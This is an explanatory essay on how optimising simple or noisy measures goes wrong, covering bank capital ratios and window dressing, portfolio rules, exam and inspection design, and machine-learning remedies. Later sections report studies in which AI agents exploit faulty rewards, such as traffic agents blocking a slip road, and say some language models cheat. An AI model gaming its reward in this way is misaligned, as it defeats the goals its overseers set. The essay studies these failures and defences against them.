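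The speed of the collapse does not prove a magnet effect, because prices might have fallen that far anyway. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* provides better evidence. It used high-frequency data on Chinese stock-index futures and found that prices became more likely to fall when a halt was imminent.

Exchanges may still have good reason to suspend trading. According to an earlier abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation. A halt may be worth some extra selling beforehand if it prevents panic selling, but perhaps not if it stops a pension fund from reducing its risk.

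## Are simple rules safer than complex ones?

China's circuit breaker was a simple rule with one index and two thresholds, so investors could easily tell when it was about to apply. A more complex rule might have been harder to anticipate, but regulators would have had to estimate more numbers from only a few past crashes, and the rule might have fitted those crashes too closely to be useful in the next one.

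### Bias and variance

Part of a model's prediction error is noise that no model could predict. The rest has two sources. Imagine fitting the same model to many different samples. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction, and variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. On average,

squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Simple models tend to have more bias and complex ones more variance. More data reduces variance but cannot remove the bias of a model that is too simple.

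Suppose a lender has borrowers in 20 postcodes whose true default rates average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It can estimate each postcode's rate separately or use the overall average for every postcode. With n loans from each postcode, the separate estimates are unbiased but have a variance of about 900/n, in squared percentage points. The overall average has a squared bias of 4, but its variance is only about 45/n because it uses 20 times as many loans.

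| Loans per postcode | Squared error, separate estimates | Squared error, overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36.0 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

The overall average ignores differences that really exist, yet it is more accurate until the lender has about 214 loans from each postcode.

### Equal shares

An investor choosing among 25 assets has a similar problem. Under the standard theory, she should find the mix with the best balance of expected return and risk. To do that, she must estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. The 1/N rule, which puts the same amount into each asset, requires no estimates.

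DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, tested 14 models for choosing a portfolio, including several designed to reduce estimation error. They judged the models on returns from outside the estimation period in seven datasets. None of the models consistently beat 1/N, the rule of dividing money equally among the N available assets. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the optimised portfolios would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

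The main reason is that past returns are a very noisy guide to expected returns. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an estimate of its average annual return from ten years of data has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Even 250 years of data would leave a standard error of 1.1 points. An optimiser therefore tends to put too much money into assets whose past returns were high by luck, an error the 1/N rule cannot make.

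Equal shares are not the best possible portfolio, however. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou discuss how to beat the rule and list later methods for reducing estimation risk. Simple adjustments to the models do not seem to be enough. When Gelmini (2024) replicated the original study, the models did not systematically beat 1/N after changes to how much past data they used or how long the investor held each portfolio.

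### Simple rules for banks

Haldane and Madouros (2012), both at the Bank of England, made the same argument about bank regulation in *The dog and the frisbee*. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant.

The first Basel agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. The third, in 2010, was 616 pages long. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a large bank's risk models could contain several million parameters, although banks typically had only 20 to 30 years of data on loans and less than five on market prices.

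One simulation used an asset whose volatility followed a known formula to compare forecasts from models of different complexity. With less than about two years of data, a simple model forecast better than one with the correct formula, because the correct formula had more parameters to estimate. The correct model needed more than 100,000 trading days of data, or about 400 years, to overtake a much simpler one.

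They also tested two measures of a bank's strength. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but gives safe assets less weight. A bank with £5 million of capital, £50 million in cash and government bonds, and £50 million in company loans has a leverage ratio of 5 per cent. If the cash and bonds have a weight of zero and the loans have a weight of 100 per cent, its risk-weighted ratio is 10 per cent.

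The first test covered about 100 of the world's largest banks, of which 37 failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, these 37 had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. Among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor.

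These results are weaker evidence about overfitting than they seem. International rules set a minimum for the risk-weighted ratio but not for the leverage ratio, so banks had more reason to manipulate the risk-weighted ratio, as they later did with their internal models. The leverage ratio may have worked well partly because it was not a target. The US results fit this explanation, since US banks already had to meet a leverage limit. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge that the limit may have pushed those banks towards riskier assets. Their other explanation for the US results is that the risks of small banks are easier to model.

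Another test gives more convincing evidence of overfitting. Haldane and Madouros predicted US bank failures from five indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted the model to random samples of banks and tested it on banks outside the sample, repeating this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than any of the indicators alone, and worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. Only about 5 per cent of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 contained about five failures from which to estimate five effects. With 1,000 banks, the five-indicator model did better than giving every bank the same chance, but still worse than liquidity alone.

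All the banks in this test came from the same period, so the test could not show what would happen if regulators announced that they would judge banks by liquidity alone.

### Gaming a simple rule

The example bank gives reason to doubt that a leverage limit is harder to game than a more complex rule. Supporters of simple rules often claim that such rules are "tougher to game", as Kwak (2012) reports.

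| What the bank does | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Holds £50 million in cash and bonds and £50 million in loans | 5% | 10% |
| Replaces the cash and bonds with company loans | 5% | 5% |
| Uses £20 million of its cash to repay debt just before it reports | 6.25% | 10% |

In the second row, the bank has become much riskier, but its leverage ratio has not changed. Haldane and Madouros recognised this danger, calling it "a classic Goodhart's Law", and proposed giving the two ratios more equal weight. In the third row, the bank looks safer for a day and can borrow the money again the next morning.

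Banks can do this easily through repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, examined daily repo records for 36 large euro-area banks from 2016 to 2021. The banks cut the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5 per cent, or €66 billion, before the end of each quarter, and by up to 25 per cent, or €132 billion, before the end of the year.

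The timing strongly suggests that they did this to improve their reported figures. Two-week repos began to fall 10 or 11 trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. In each case, the fall began at about the point when a new loan would still be on the books on the reporting date. Banks with low leverage ratios made larger cuts, as did banks that regulators class as globally important, which can face higher capital requirements if their year-end balance sheets are large. A bank's risk-weighted ratio made no difference, as we would expect, because cash has a risk weight of zero.

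The practice also grew after euro-area banks began disclosing their leverage ratios in early 2015, according to BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades*. Major banks cut their borrowing from US money market funds by $35 billion at the end of 2015 and by $145 billion at the end of 2017.

The problem is partly that regulators measure the ratio on a single day. *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2017) compared banks from countries with different reporting rules. Euro-area and Swiss banks, which reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, sharply cut their borrowing in one large part of the US repo market at quarter-end. US and UK banks, which reported mostly daily averages, hardly changed theirs. Japanese banks also reported as of the last day,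 but did not cut their borrowing much.

Averaging the leverage ratio over 63 trading days makes the trick nearly useless. If the example bank shrinks its balance sheet on one of those days, its average ratio rises only from 5 to about 5.02 per cent. The averaged rule is still simple, and a complex ratio measured on one day would have the same weakness as a simple one. But averaging does not solve the problem in the second row of the table, a shift into riskier assets. A leverage limit does not respond to that shift unless regulators add risk weights, which again require estimates.

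Regulators now generally use both ratios. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in July 2026, describes the leverage ratio as valuable protection against errors in measuring risk, and notes that banks arrange their balance sheets to meet both requirements as efficiently as possible. According to Zawya's *Bank of England sets out plan to ease bank leverage rules*, the leverage ratio was meant as a backstop but had become the binding limit for three of the seven major UK banks, and the Bank planned to relax it by about 0.2 percentage points. The ratio had become binding partly because average risk weights fell. The Bank found some evidence that lending had become safer, but it also found growth in complex, opaque lending, whose risks are harder to measure.

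Rules of thumb tend to last when nobody involved has a conflicting aim, as Burns argued in his reply to John and colleagues. A dog's rule for catching a frisbee works partly because the frisbee does not change course to avoid the dog. The 1/N rule has a similar advantage, because companies do not change their behaviour to spoil one investor's portfolio. However, when a regulator adopts a leverage limit, banks have a reason to change their behaviour in response.

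### Why a much larger model can overfit less

In his essay, Sohl-Dickstein also considers the opposite remedy, making the model much more complex. He fitted three models to the same 10 data points. The model with 4 parameters followed the points smoothly but could not pass through all of them. The one with 10 parameters passed through every point but swung wildly elsewhere, like the degree-4 curve for the spring. The one with 10,000 parameters also passed through every point but curved smoothly between them.

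As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak when the model has about as many parameters as there are data points, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

With 10 parameters and 10 data points, there is usually only one exact fit, even if its parameters are extreme. With 10,000 parameters there are infinitely many exact fits, and common training methods tend to find one with small parameters. Suppose a model has one feature and is fitted to one data point, where the feature equals 0.1 and the correct prediction is 1. Its parameter must be 10, so it will predict 10 wherever the feature equals 1. If the model also has a second feature, which equals 1 at the data point, many pairs of parameters fit exactly, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. With that pair, the model predicts about 1.09 where both features equal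 1.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. In a linear model, it ends at this smallest pair if it starts from zero. Ridge regression approaches the same pair as its penalty shrinks towards zero. A very large model can therefore avoid wild predictions without an added penalty, because the training method acts as regularisation.

For the same remedy to work in an institution, there would have to be several ways to get a perfect score and some tendency to choose the least extreme. Suppose a school must get every pupil through a basic test, which takes four hours of drilling a week. If the school has only four hours, it will do nothing else, but if it has ten, it can spend the other six on a broader education, and teachers who care about that probably will. But if the school's funding rises with every extra mark, it has a reason to drill for all ten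 hours. Once a model fits its data exactly, its training loss is zero and cannot fall any further, whereas profits and sales have no such limit.

Sohl-Dickstein's own examples of greater capacity would help by reducing the conflict between proxy and goal, which has little to do with double descent. Research into clean energy, for instance, might let an economy produce more without polluting more. He also warns that blindly making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals would be a terrible idea.

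### More capable agents and faulty rewards

Double descent reduces the harm from sampling error, but a larger model may be better at exploiting a misspecified proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated settings. They increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, and measured the true reward.

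| Setting | Faulty rewards tested | True reward fell in larger models | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the goal was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small models let a car join a motorway from a slip road, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped it from joining at all. If nine cars travel at 100 km/h while a tenth car stands still, the average speed of all ten is 90 km/h. If letting the tenth car in slows all ten to 80 km/h, the average is lower, even though every car can now complete its journey.

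Most of the faulty rewards correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, so a quick check would not have revealed the danger. Factors other than model size also mattered. Traffic agents with finer control over their acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the Atari game, longer training on one of the faulty rewards eventually did harm, though larger models did not.

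Some of the harm that Pan and colleagues found depends on how they defined the goal. In the insulin task, larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as worse because the true reward was the cost of treatment. Many patients would disagree, but the traffic results are harder to dispute.

Pan and colleagues also tried to check larger models by measuring how differently they behaved from a small, trusted one. On at least one task, each of their three detectors did worse than chance or only a little better.

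It is less clear whether larger language models exploit rewards more. Gao and colleagues found little effect when they compared two sizes. Among recent models, the more capable ones do not always cheat more. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated far less than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the companies train their models differently, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

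## Do randomness, secrecy and several measures help?

The larger traffic agents could learn to block the slip road because their reward had the same flaw throughout training. A flaw is harder to exploit if nobody can predict which measure will count, or if another measure without that flaw also counts. Machine-learning researchers, schools, employers and inspectors have tried both approaches.

### How noise limits overfitting

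Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network, often half of them, at each step of training. The training program usually scales up the remaining parts to compensate. After training, the network runs with every part switched on.

A linear model with two features shows the effect. Suppose both features equal 1 and the correct prediction is 1. Without noise, slopes of 1 and 0 fit as well as slopes of ½ and ½. Now suppose that at every step each feature has an even chance of becoming 0 or 2. The average prediction stays the same, but a slope of w adds w² to the average squared error, so training minimises

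(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

A model that uses only one feature can reduce this to ½, with a slope of ½, while a model that uses both can reduce it to ⅓, with a slope of ⅓ on each. The noise therefore acts like a ridge penalty and favours models that spread their reliance over several features.

Dropout helps when a model relies too much on an accident of its training data. Suppose most of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass. When dropout removes the parts of the network that detect grass, the model can still lower its loss by using horns and legs, so it learns to use those too. But if every cow in the data stands on grass, grass remains an excellent predictor, and dropout won't teach the model to ignore it.

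Dropout spreads the slopes across the inputs because one miss of 2 adds more squared error (4) than two misses of 1 (2). Random measurement has a similar effect on people only if they also have a reason to avoid one large miss more than several small ones.

### Announced tests and surprise tests

Sohl-Dickstein suggests giving quizzes at random times, so that students study the material instead of cramming. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates who don't know which part of a subject the exam will cover have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote him in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*.

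People who don't know what will be measured might also give up. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares pupils with drivers on a road that the police can only partly patrol. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down only there. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers slow down along the whole road when the expected fine is high enough, but otherwise they don't slow down at all.

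Suppose a course has 100 equally important topics and the exam covers 25. A pupil would spend up to four hours on a topic that was certain to come up. If the school announces nothing, each topic has a one in four chance of appearing, so the pupil would spend at most one hour on it. If the school instead publishes a list of 50 topics and draws the 25 from it, the pupil would spend up to two hours on each listed topic. The table shows how many topics different pupils would learn.

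| Hours the pupil needs per topic | School announces the 25 topics | School lists 50 topics | School announces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult. In a class made up of the first and last kinds of pupil, announcing nothing produces more total learning only if more than a quarter are quick. Withholding the topics works better when the exam is longer. With 50 questions, an unannounced topic would be worth two hours of study, and the pupil in the middle row would learn all 100 topics.

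The police can also benefit from concentrating a limited threat. Suppose drivers stop speeding when the chance of a fine reaches 20 per cent, but the police can manage only 10 per cent on average. If they spread their patrols evenly, they deter nobody. If they move all the patrols to half of the days, and drivers know which days, they deter speeding half of the time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that random bursts of heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

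### When employees don't know which work will count

Surprise is useful in Lazear's example because the exam can't cover everything. Ederer and colleagues show that uncertainty can help even when an employer measures every task.

Suppose a caretaker looks after two buildings. The owner inspects both and wants both in good condition. Raising one building's inspection score by a point takes 25 per cent more effort than raising the other's, but only the caretaker knows which building is harder. If he raises the easier building's score by e points and the harder one's by h, the effort costs him ½(e + 1.25h)² pounds.

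If the owner pays £4 a point for each building, the caretaker will put all his effort into the easier one. A higher rate for the harder building would solve this, but the owner doesn't know which building that is. Letting the caretaker choose which building earns the higher rate won't help, because he will choose the one he finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed, announced rates can get both kinds of caretaker to work on both buildings.

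Now suppose the owner announces that a coin toss after the inspections will decide which building counts, at £9 a point. A caretaker who neglects one building may earn nothing. With a pay rate of β and a cost ratio of λ, his best choice satisfies

e + λh = β/(1 + λ) and e − h = log(λ)/(rβ),

where r is how strongly he dislikes risk, provided he works on both buildings at all.

| Scheme | Points on the easier building | Points on the harder building |
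|---|---|---|
| £4 a point for both | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.02 | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.005 | 4.09 | 0.00 |

The most cautious caretaker nearly balances his work, much as the model with dropout balances its slopes. The last caretaker minds risk so little that the coin toss hardly affects him.

The owner pays more to get this balance. Suppose each inspection score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the owner adjusts a fixed sum until the caretaker is only just willing to take the job. With r at 0.1, the caretaker's total expected pay is about £9.60 under the announced rates and £12.10 with the coin toss. Only 6 pence of the difference comes from the toss itself, because he has removed most of that risk by balancing his work. The rest arises because his pay now depends on one error-prone inspection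 at a high rate instead of two at a lower rate.

Ederer and colleagues find that the coin toss isn't worth this drawback if the employer knows which task is easier, cares little about balance between the tasks, or employs people who hardly mind risk. It works best when the tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, or when the employee is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate.

Their comparison covers only pay that rises in a straight line with each score. They concede that a more complicated published formula could do better, but argue that employees would find it hard to understand. Some such formulas are simple, though. For example, the owner could pay £9 a point for whichever building scores lower. If the inspections were accurate, the caretaker would earn 1.78 points on each building, with no coin toss.

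The rule for the coin toss can be public, because only the outcome is unknown. Keeping a fixed rule secret is less reliable, since people can learn it from past results. The magazine U.S. News publishes the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. According to Ederer and colleagues, some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise the median entry score, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would reveal less about its methods, though it was still publishing the weights in 2013. If it hid the weights without changing them, schools could infer something about them by comparing each year's ranking with their own figures. Secrecy also makes it harder for a school to challenge a mistake.

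### Unpredictable inspections in Chile

In Chile it is illegal to catch or sell Pacific hake in September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the national fisheries agency to test different ways of enforcing the ban. They randomly chose which markets were inspected, how often inspectors came, and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. They also sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake, which gave them a held-out measure of illegal sales that did not depend on what the inspectors found.

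Suppose a vendor works at one market on Sundays and Wednesdays, earns $20 from hake each day she sells it, and is fined $80 if caught. If the inspector always comes on Wednesday, she sells hake only on Sunday. If the inspector picks one of the two days at random, the expected fine is $40 a day and she stops selling it. But if the fine is only $30, the expected fine is $15 a day, so she sells on both days. As with the exam, unpredictable checks deter more only if the threat is still large enough after being spread out.

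In the experiment, predictable inspections became less effective as vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. More frequent inspections backfired. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which vendors also learn from each visit how to avoid a fine, such as by hiding the hake. Suppose a vendor earns $20 a day from selling hake, hiding it costs her $2 a day, and her expected fine without hiding it is $40. If hiding works 30 per cent of the time, she loses $10 a day on average. If practice raises this to 60 per cent, she gains $2. Vendors who saw inspectors more often hid and froze more fish, according to the Cato Institute's *Slippery Fish*, a summary of the research.

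The researchers also tried a campaign that told consumers why they should not eat hake in September. In the 2019 version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak reported that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. Infrequent, unpredictable inspections appeared to be the most cost-effective option, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*. J-PAL, a research network that supported the trial, adds that the agency later made its inspections less predictable.

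The random assignment and the mystery shoppers make this strong evidence that the timing of inspections matters, although inspections reduced illegal sales without ending them. Dropout has no equivalent of the hidden fish, because the photographs used in training do not change in response to earlier training steps.

### Admission by lottery

Sohl-Dickstein also proposes that selective schools and employers rank their candidates and then draw lots, with each candidate's chance proportional to

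1 / (number of top-tier candidates + candidate's rank).

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places at a school. The school considers 100 of the applicants top-tier, and it scales the chances of admission so that it fills 100 places on average.

| Rank | Chance with a strict cut-off | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 41% |
| 100 | 100% | 21% |
| 101 | 0% | 21% |
| 500 | 0% | 7% |
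| 1,000 | 0% | 4% |

Sohl-Dickstein expects applicants to waste less effort on polishing their applications, which seems correct for those near the cut-off. Moving up from 101st to 100th place would raise an applicant's chance by a tenth of a percentage point instead of guaranteeing a place. But only about 29 of the 100 places would go to the top 100 applicants. If the ranking has normally distributed errors, the top 100 are still the best on average, so the school would give up a lot. It would lose less if very high scores came mostly from huge errors, as in the employer's test with power-law errors. A lottery would then resemble a quantilizer, which also does not always choose the top option.

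This lottery also differs from the caretaker's coin toss, which encourages him to do both jobs by changing which work counts. In the admissions lottery, the same application is still the only way to improve one's chances, but each improvement is worth less. This reduces the reward for studying as well as for polishing an essay.

A milder version would admit the top 50 applicants outright and draw the other 50 at random from the next 100. On average, the top 100 applicants would get 75 of the 100 places, and moving one place in the ranking would change an applicant's chance by at most 50 percentage points.

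### Several reward models at once

Developers of language models can replace a single reward model with an ensemble, a group of models trained to do the same job. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a setting like Gao and colleagues', with a larger model in place of human judges. They scored each answer by the lowest score any member gave it, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among members. Both methods practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n selection. They also reduced it in reinforcement learning, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it.

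Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion the same year. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members' training differed from the start and not only in the final stage. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average score | Lowest score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
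| Short and correct | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, with a phrase that A overrates | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 3 |
| Long and padded | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.3 | 8 | 4 |

Between the first two answers, choosing by average score selects the wrong one, while choosing by lowest score selects the correct one. Once the padded answer is available, both rules select it, because all three models overrate length. A fourth model trained on the same human judgements would probably overrate length too.

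The same limit applies to averages. If each of k reward models has an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, the error variance of their average is

c + (1 − c)/k.

With c at 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, but no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. An ensemble can therefore remove much of the sampling error that differs between its members, but not a misspecification they all share.

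*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a 2026 preprint by Disha Singha, uses disagreement differently, reducing the weight of a reward when several estimates of an action's value disagree or when the people judging the action do. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking, a result that comes from small grid worlds. But the method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, which isn't true of the padded answer. The study also used three simulated annotators instead of people, so it provides little evidence about whether real annotators disagree more when the errors are larger.

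### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

An ensemble covers only the few reward models that developers train. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every goal that has a given correlation with the proxy under the original system's behaviour. They train a system to do as well as possible on whichever of these goals it would score lowest on.

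This sounds impossible to compute, but it reduces to a penalty much like the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. As before, measure score and goal in standard deviations from their averages under the original system. With a correlation of r,

goal = r × score + √(1 − r²) × other,

where "other" is now uncorrelated with the score. If the chi-squared divergence is D, the squared changes in the averages of "score" and "other" can add up to at most D. In the worst case "other" falls as far as this allows, so

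gain in goal ≥ r × gain in score − √(1 − r²) × √(D − (gain in score)²).

For a correlation of 0.8 and a gain in score of 1, the guarantees are as follows.

| Divergence D | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |

The new guarantee is never lower than the old one, but both reach zero at the same divergence, here about 2.8. The new formula therefore gives a better estimate of how much a system is guaranteed to improve, but it does not prove that any additional system is safe.

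Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training. It had better worst-case results than the older method and competitive results on the true reward. In the language-model task, an ensemble improved only slightly on the original model's true reward and did worse than the new method in the worst case. The worst-case results are less impressive because only the new method trains for that measure.

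Developers must also choose r without seeing the true goal, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to find the best value. They chose values from 0.3 to 0.9. The correlation also provides no information about behaviour the original system never tried, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. When a trained system behaved in ways the original never had, Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its reward figures and reported separately how often this happened.

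A second version assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. This makes the method less cautious, because it no longer has to prepare for bizarre goals. But its advantage shrank in tests where the goal included features missing from the proxy, since considering every weighting of the known features does not help with missing ones. In the traffic task, for instance, the proxy included speed but the goal included journey time.

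### Company scorecards

Companies have the same problem when they judge staff by several figures. In 1992 Robert Kaplan and David Norton popularised the "balanced scorecard", which adds measures of customers, internal processes and learning to the usual financial ones. An extra measure's category matters less to whether it helps than whether it has the same flaws as the others.

In the earlier garage example, a bonus for repairs achieved only a fifth of the possible gain because it ignored honest diagnosis, which was worth twice as much. Adding the number of parts fitted changes nothing if that number also depends only on repairs. But suppose the garage adds a measure of how few cars come back with the same fault, and this depends only on diagnosis. If the new measure has twice the weight of the repair count, the bonus rewards both kinds of effort in proportion to their value and, apart from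 the cost of risk, achieves the whole possible gain.

That calculation again leaves out unnecessary repairs. A mechanic who replaces a sound exhaust raises the repair count and the number of parts fitted, and the car doesn't come back with the same fault. The mechanic therefore scores well on all three measures, just as the padded answer scored too high on all three reward models. The two capital ratios for banks are a better pair, because a shift into riskier assets that leaves the leverage ratio unchanged will lower the risk-weighted ratio.

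Combining several measures, whether in an ensemble or a scorecard, therefore helps only if an action that exploits one measure does badly on another and the combining rule gives that bad result enough weight. Random measurement similarly helps only if the optimiser's expected loss when the neglected part counts is greater than its expected gain when that part doesn't.

The similarity is weaker in cost and adaptation. Developers can add as much noise to a neural network as improves its results on held-out data, without the extra pay that workers would need for putting up with it. To deter unnecessary repairs, a garage could ask an independent mechanic to re-examine a few cars, chosen at random after the work is finished. If an unnecessary repair earns one of the garage's own mechanics £20 and the garage checks one car in 50, the penalty must exceed £1,000 to deter someone who doesn't mind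 risk. Checking one car in ten would lower this to £200, but the garage's mechanics would learn much sooner what the independent mechanic fails to notice.
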